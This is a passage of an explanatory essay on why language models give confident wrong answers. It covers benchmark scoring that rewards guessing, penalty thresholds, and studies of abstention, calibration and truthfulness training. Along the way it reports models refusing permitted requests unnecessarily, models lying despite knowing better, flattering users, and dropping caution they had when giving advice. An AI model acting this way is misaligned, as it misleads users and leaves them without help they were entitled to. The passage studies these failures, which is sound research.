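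Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from abstaining when unsure. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even on a question about someone's birthday, where a blind guess earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that abstains when unsure will rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

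In mid-2025 the researchers reviewed ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model rates replies from 1 to 10. It is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" may score lower than a wrong answer.

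The researchers also reran the SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and its more cautious successor, which they call GPT-5-mini. Under ordinary instructions, o4-mini was again more accurate, at 20.6% to 16.0%, despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so ordinary scoring had hidden GPT-5-mini's slightly greater knowledge.

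None of these studies changed how a developer scores its models and then measured whether the models became more honest, so the link from scoring to behaviour is an inference. OpenAI accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. The inference is reasonable, because developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by the resulting scores. Some scoring has changed. In 2026, Anthropic reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as the Omniscience index does.

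### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer is right with probability p earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average if it answers, and 0 if it abstains.

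| Penalty L | Answer only if more sure than | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Examiners have subtracted points for wrong answers for decades, for example in India's engineering entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT, and they tell candidates about the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose that questions for models also state how errors and abstentions are scored, which they call an "open rubric". Their version gives t points for an abstention instead of subtracting points for an error, because that is simpler to explain. Under both schemes, the best strategy is to answer only when confidence is above t.

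Scoring with a range of penalties can also show differences between models that a single penalty would miss. The three imaginary models described earlier each get 60 of 100 questions right, but A is always 60% confident, B is either 90% or 30% confident, and C is always 95% confident. The scores below assume that each model follows the threshold for the stated penalty.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
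| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | −60 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −300 |

A and C tie at a penalty of 1, but at 3, A abstains throughout, while C goes on answering and loses 60 points.

A penalty can only deter errors that a model has some reason to doubt. A model that is 95% sure of a false version of the en passant rule should still state that version at any penalty below 19. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

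### Two answers and a consistency check

The researchers then tested whether open rubrics would reward a developer for reducing errors. In February 2026 they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

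Under ordinary scoring, all four models did worse with the safeguard, so a developer who compared only accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost between 3 and 13 points of accuracy.

The researchers repeated the test with the scoring stated in each question. Each cell shows the average score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

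| Model | Scoring not stated, penalty 0 | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, then 0.61 | 0.71, then 0.73 | 0.46, then 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, then 0.42 | 0.50, then 0.51 | 0.18, then 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, then 0.36 | 0.49, then 0.51 | 0.22, then 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, then 0.34 | 0.46, then 0.47 | 0.14, then 0.17 |

With open rubrics, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. The small gains at penalty 0 come from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers because abstaining is pointless there. The safeguard also helped when the researchers subtracted a point for errors without telling the models. For example, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. So the penalty itself creates the incentive to adopt the safeguard. Stating the penalty lets a model guess on one test and abstain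 on another, so a cautious model doesn't lose points where guessing is harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from this at penalty 0, getting 37% right when it was free to abstain and 46% when told to guess.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions told it to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough.

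### Whether models act on the stated penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found an even weaker response. Models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, so their scores became strongly negative, while the calibration of their stated confidence hardly changed. Giving the models the best decision rule improved their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so they had usable confidence estimates but didn't act on them.

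*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates the effect of the penalty from that of the wording. The main tests covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but it lowered them by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. These models responded to the explicit option to abstain, but hardly at all to the threshold.

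The wording may also explain why, in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o was far more cautious than the stated threshold required, while the four models on SimpleQA weren't cautious enough. GPT-4o's options included abstaining, which may have worked like Moon's extra line. The models and questions also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model rate the probability that its own answer was true, corrected the ratings using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer rated below the threshold. The models then answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. But when Moon corrected the ratings using one set of trivia questions and applied the same correction to another set, the method could score worse than abstaining every time. Moon's models are small,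 and the SimpleQA results suggest that leading models follow a stated threshold better.

### Outside the exam

People who ask a chatbot about a rule almost never state how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the situation. A made-up acronym does little harm, while an overestimate of how many people an elevator can carry could be dangerous. A wrong chess rule matters more in a tournament than in a friendly game, and a model has to guess which one the user is playing. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstention also provides no category for "I think it can wait, but I'm not certain", which may be the most useful reply from an unsure model.

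SimpleQA tests isolated facts, so the experiment doesn't show how models would respond to penalties on questions about rules. If models state false rules mostly because they have learned the pattern poorly rather than because they are guessing, a penalty might change little, since they may not be uncertain about those rules.

The scoring argument also doesn't directly explain why models deny their ignorance. Hardly any ordinary tests ask a model whether it knows a subject and then grade the reply. A model that has learned to always commit to an answer might also say yes when asked "are you sure you know this rule?", but none of these experiments included that question.

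## Why truthfulness training leaves false confidence in place

Besides penalising wrong answers on tests, developers can train a model directly to admit what it doesn't know, and they say they want that behaviour. Under OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Such training has made some models abstain much more often. It is far more doubtful that it works on an error a model repeats every time, such as a false rule it learned as true.

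### What each kind of training rewards

In the simplest method, developers ask a model questions with known answers and separate those it can answer from those it can't. They then fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) to answer the questions it can and reply "I don't know" to the others. In a variant called R-Tuning, the model learns to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

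Separating the questions a model can answer from those it can't is hard. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) examined an earlier method that counted a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. They used Pythia, whose pretraining text is public, and searched that text for each answer. They found the answers to 94.7% of the questions the method called unanswerable, the same share as for the whole test set (10,672 of 11,266 questions). The method was therefore no better than random selection at finding questions whose answers were missing from the pretraining text.

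But a model doesn't retain everything it has read. If it answers a question differently each time, "I don't know" is an honest reply even when the answer appeared in its training text. So the old label may serve users better than Kusuma and colleagues think.

Yona and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that the training examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. Training the model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have, and training it to state a fact it doesn't know teaches it to bluff.

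Reinforcement learning avoids fixed examples by rewarding the model's own replies. A method called TruthRL gives a positive reward for a right answer, a negative one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention, much like the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, object that these rewards treat a hesitant error and a confident one alike. Their own reward for an answer is:

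r = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to each piece of text in its answer. A wrong answer earns −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.05 at 0.3. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. With five other attempts, abstaining earns 0.48 if all were wrong and −0.48 if all were right. The method reduced calibration error by 30.8% on average across two models and three sets of questions, but the models could consult documents in these tests.

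Both methods sample a group of replies to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Zhang and colleagues note that a group made up entirely of abstentions teaches the model nothing, because no reply beats the average. The same happens when every reply makes the same error. If a model always wrongly answers that an en passant capture can be made on a later move, TruthRL penalises every reply equally, so training on that question doesn't change the model. The confidence term in the newer method helps only if the false replies differ in wording, and even then it just favours the least confident one. The model could still become more cautious about en passant by learning from other questions, but only if something inside it marked this question as similar to ones it had got wrong.

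In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession", a report on their own conduct separate from the answer, and rewarded the report for honesty. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but the skill didn't transfer to hallucinations. They conclude that developers can't train a model to report errors that it doesn't represent internally. Another possible explanation is that a habit learned on one kind of fault doesn't carry over to another, even when the model has the necessary information.

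Training does work better when a model demonstrably knows the truth. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) collected five situations in which Claude models made false statements despite evidence that they knew better. Fine-tuning on honest replies to unrelated prompts raised the average share of honest replies from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Neither method taught the models the relevant facts, so they must have known them already. The researchers chose the situations because the models were dishonest in them, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how honest Claude is in ordinary use.

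### The argument from missing discrimination

Yona and colleagues explain the difference between lies and mistakes with an argument that has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training can make a model abstain on its errors, and not on its right answers, only if something inside the model differs between them.
2. A confident error often looks the same from inside as a right answer.
3. Truthfulness training therefore changes how often a model abstains and how sure it sounds much more than it changes the model's awareness of which answers are wrong.

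The need for an internal difference follows almost directly from what a network is. If two questions produce the same relevant activity, no rule based on that activity can make the model answer one and decline the other. A method for adding abstention after training, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, shows how much depends on the size of the difference. They try a model on questions with known answers and set a cut-off so that it answers only those on which it is most confident. Apart from a small correction for the number of questions, they prove that:

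share of given answers that are right ≥ (share of right answers kept ÷ share of questions answered) × original accuracy

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and answers only the half on which it is most confident. If that half contains at least 80% of its right answers, at least 96% of the answers it gives are right (0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5). If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, that half contains only 50% of its right answers, and accuracy stays at 60%. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble those used to set the confidence cut-off, which may not have been true in Moon's experiment, where a correction based on one set of trivia did badly on another.

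Training on the correct answers can create a difference that the model lacked, so an existing one isn't always necessary. But a model that has learned to recognise "the capture can wait" as false has just learned the rule for that question. The argument is therefore about whether awareness can improve on questions that training didn't cover.

Only some confident errors look like knowledge. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, association errors, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago, were hard to tell from right answers. But most of Llama's mistakes were guesses, which left a trace that training could use. Even so, a model with a typical AUROC must withhold many of its right answers to avoid most of its errors.

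Yona and colleagues argue that models have gained mostly knowledge and little awareness of its limits. Part of their evidence is a chart of leading models' results on the SimpleQA Verified test. Most of the models seldom declined to answer and made many errors. Those that often declined also gave fewer right answers. None combined high accuracy with few errors.

The chart compares models at a single time, so it can't show where earlier gains came from. To test the claim, researchers would have to track both forced-answer accuracy and discrimination across model generations. Yona and colleagues also cite findings that longer reasoning raises hallucination rates and weakens abstention. These effects can't be inherent to reasoning, because gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions.

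### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models directly on self-knowledge. The models learned to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on topics left out of training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Part of this gain may come from a change of method, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state a number but read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity.

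The researchers then asked what the predictions were tracking. For each question, they measured accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the right option. They also calculated output consistency, from the same probabilities instead of from repeated questions:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely, which gives a consistency of 0. A consistency of 1 means that the model always picks the same option. The imaginary models below answer a four-option question about en passant.

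| Model | Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Learned a false rule | 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Consistency separates guessing from knowledge, but a model can apply a false rule as consistently as a true one. On medical topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own success correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It strongly overestimated its chances on many questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted a chance below 25%, the success rate of a blind guess among four options, even though it did worse than that on many questions.

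In arithmetic, the pattern was reversed, with predictions matching accuracy almost perfectly (0.99) and consistency less well (0.84). The test problems were easy multiplications, and the training problems included harder multiplications and easy additions, so the models had already learned how well they did on very similar problems. When the researchers gave the arithmetic-trained models questions about science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions shifted from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less like the training data. The correlation was moderate (0.49), so similarity explains only part of the shift.

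Yax and colleagues think the models learned two skills. One is judging how consistent their own answers are, which works for any question and appears early in training. The other resembles what an observer would know after watching a model long enough to learn which topics it is bad at. When the researchers read the predictions from the middle of the network instead of the end, the predictions still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The judgment of consistency therefore isn't just a copy of the final output.

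The study didn't include the rules of games, but its findings seem to apply to them. A model that has learned the false en passant rule gives the same answer every time, so if developers train it on general trivia to state its confidence, it should report high confidence in the false rule. The training would also give users more reason to trust that reported confidence. Questions about chess rules that expose the mistake could teach the model to doubt the false rule, but anyone with the answers to those questions could teach it the correct rule instead.

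The observer's kind of knowledge would be more useful for a subject that a model handles badly throughout. After many wrong answers about Pax Renaissance, a model might learn to distrust its next answer about the game, even on a rule it had never been tested on.

The ten models were small and answered without reasoning. A larger model that reasons might detect that a false rule conflicts with recorded games it has memorized. The researchers deliberately prevented this to isolate recall.

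### Whether training hides a signal that exists

On a rival view, models already have a usable sense of their limits, and post-training teaches them not to show it. The people who rate answers are then partly responsible. Okumura reviews research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that users tend to prefer replies that match their expectations over accurate ones, and that models may learn this preference through training. Preferring agreement isn't quite the same as preferring certainty, though. Yona and colleagues take seriously the objection that users like decisive answers and that this partly explains why assistants sound so sure, but they reply that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything else.

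Stronger evidence comes from models that lose their honesty and quickly regain it. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions. The model then fabricated answers to questions that have no valid answer because they rest on a false premise, such as one asking for the name of Singapore's biggest volcano. After only 60 small updates on examples of honest refusals, it regained much of its lost honesty.

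The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, using the model's internal activity from before the fine-tuning. The classifier still worked well on the fine-tuned model, so the signal had survived and only its effect on the answers had weakened.

Shi and colleagues then returned selected parts of the network to their earlier values. Before this repair, the model declined questions about invented concepts 13.8 points more often than answerable ones. Afterwards, the gap was 35.8 points. Its accuracy on the questions it had specialised in hardly changed, going from 30.7% to 30.3%. The repaired model still failed to answer most of these questions correctly, and accuracy doesn't measure whether it had become better at declining the ones it would get wrong.

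Context can suppress caution as well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on six scenarios about companies that use generative AI. Each scenario contained a statistical link that didn't justify a causal claim, for instance because there was no control group. Depending on the model, replies pointed out the weakness in 91.7% to 100% of cases when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice. Of the 200 replies to prompts for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, only one kept the caution.

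Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", and between 71.4% and 100% recovered it. The models evidently had the knowledge and left it out when a user wanted advice. But the prompt mentioned causality, the subject of the flaw, so it gave far more help than a plain "are you sure?" would. The right response in every scenario was to withhold judgement, so the experiment can't show whether the same prompt would also make models doubt sound evidence.

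The rival view therefore explains some confident replies, which come from models that detect a problem but have learned, or been prompted by the context, to ignore it. In these experiments, however, the problem was visible in the question, as a false premise, an invented concept or weak evidence. A model that has learned a false rule as true has no such cue. Yona and colleagues similarly doubt that models have a hidden representation of truth for every obscure fact, which some researchers hope to find with better methods. They think it more promising to make models report the confidence they already have.

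### What caution gains and what it costs

Prompts can recover some of that confidence without training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state their confidence, described rewards for each outcome and added principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. Under those rewards, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure.

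Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The figures below, calculated from the published rates, show the outcomes per 100 questions for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 23 | 6 | 71 |
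| I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Most confident answers only, at the same coverage | 38 | 18 | 44 |

The I-CALM prompt removed more than half of GPT-5 mini's errors but also led it to withhold about 19% of the answers it would have got right. More than a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, although the threshold called for fewer than 30%. The plain instruction to admit uncertainty gave the lowest error rate but lost about half of the right answers. Ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt, though the prompt did better on average across the three models tested. Neither approach changed the models, so the gains must come from information about uncertainty that the models already contained.

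Developers have achieved similar gains in released products. In the clearest recent case, Meta's Muse Spark improved on the Omniscience index mainly by abstaining more. Its hallucination rate fell from 73% to 38% with version 1.1 in July 2026 (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*), while its accuracy stayed roughly flat (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With version 1.2 a month later, the hallucination rate fell to 28% and accuracy fell from 41% to 38%, according to Artificial Analysis. The shares of wrong answers below, and the first model's accuracy, are calculated from these figures and the index scores.

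| Version | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | about 44% | about 40% | 73% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 41% | about 22% | 38% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38% | about 17% | 28% |

Over the two updates, wrong answers fell by about 23 points and right answers by about 6. The original model had nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, so if it had abstained at random, it would have lost about one right answer for every error avoided. Muse Spark lost roughly one for every four. It therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong, which is good evidence that it had usable information about its errors. Meta may also have added knowledge between versions, which would hide some of the lost right answers.

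Further caution seems to be helping less. When version 1.3 appeared in September, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy had dropped another 3 points at one reasoning setting and 1 point at the highest, again because the model abstained more. Artificial Analysis reported a lower hallucination rate only for the setting that lost 3 points.

Abstaining on trivia also doesn't make a model truthful in every respect. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives the model an average score of 1.67 for "input hallucination" in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. GPT-5.5 scored 1.22 and Claude Opus 4.8 1.34. Muse Spark 1.1 also refused requests unnecessarily more often than the other models in the comparison, though all the scores were close to the good end of the scale.

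### Hedging that matches the model's own state

Yona and colleagues would rather keep the uncertain answers and mark them as uncertain. Their aim, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for the doubt in a model's words to match the doubt in its internal state. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am not sure" that it might well give a different one. Unlike calibration, which compares confidence with the facts, faithfulness compares what a model writes with what it would write on other attempts. A developer can therefore check it without knowing the right answer, and can train for it even on questions that nobody has answered.

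Yona and colleagues report promising results from prompting, fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses rewards to pursue the same goal. A good hedge should also give the reason for the doubt. A model should ask what the user meant if it finds a question ambiguous, and admit it if it can't recall a fact.

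The usual measure, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sets out, goes through a reply sentence by sentence:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

L is the number of sentences, dec(s) is how decisive sentence s sounds to a human reader, and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in it. To score a whole set of questions, researchers average within ten bands of internal confidence, so that a model that is confident in most of its answers doesn't score well just by always sounding confident. They exclude replies that abstain. The scores below come from applying the formula to single sentences with invented values.

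| Reply | Sounds | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dissertation title, stated flatly | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Invented dissertation title, "possibly" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| False en passant rule, stated flatly | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| False en passant rule, "I think, but I'm not certain" | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

For the dissertation, a reply that would warn the reader scores better on the measure. A chatbot that gives three different titles in three attempts is uncertain, and faithful wording would show that. For the false rule, a flat statement scores almost perfectly, while a hedge that might have sent a learner to the rulebook scores much worse. A perfectly faithful model would also tell the learner that it knows the rule, because that would match its internal state.

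Access to a rulebook wouldn't necessarily help either, because a model that is confident in the false rule might not check it. If the learner pasted in the correct rule, the model would still have to weigh it against the false one, which it held with 97% confidence.
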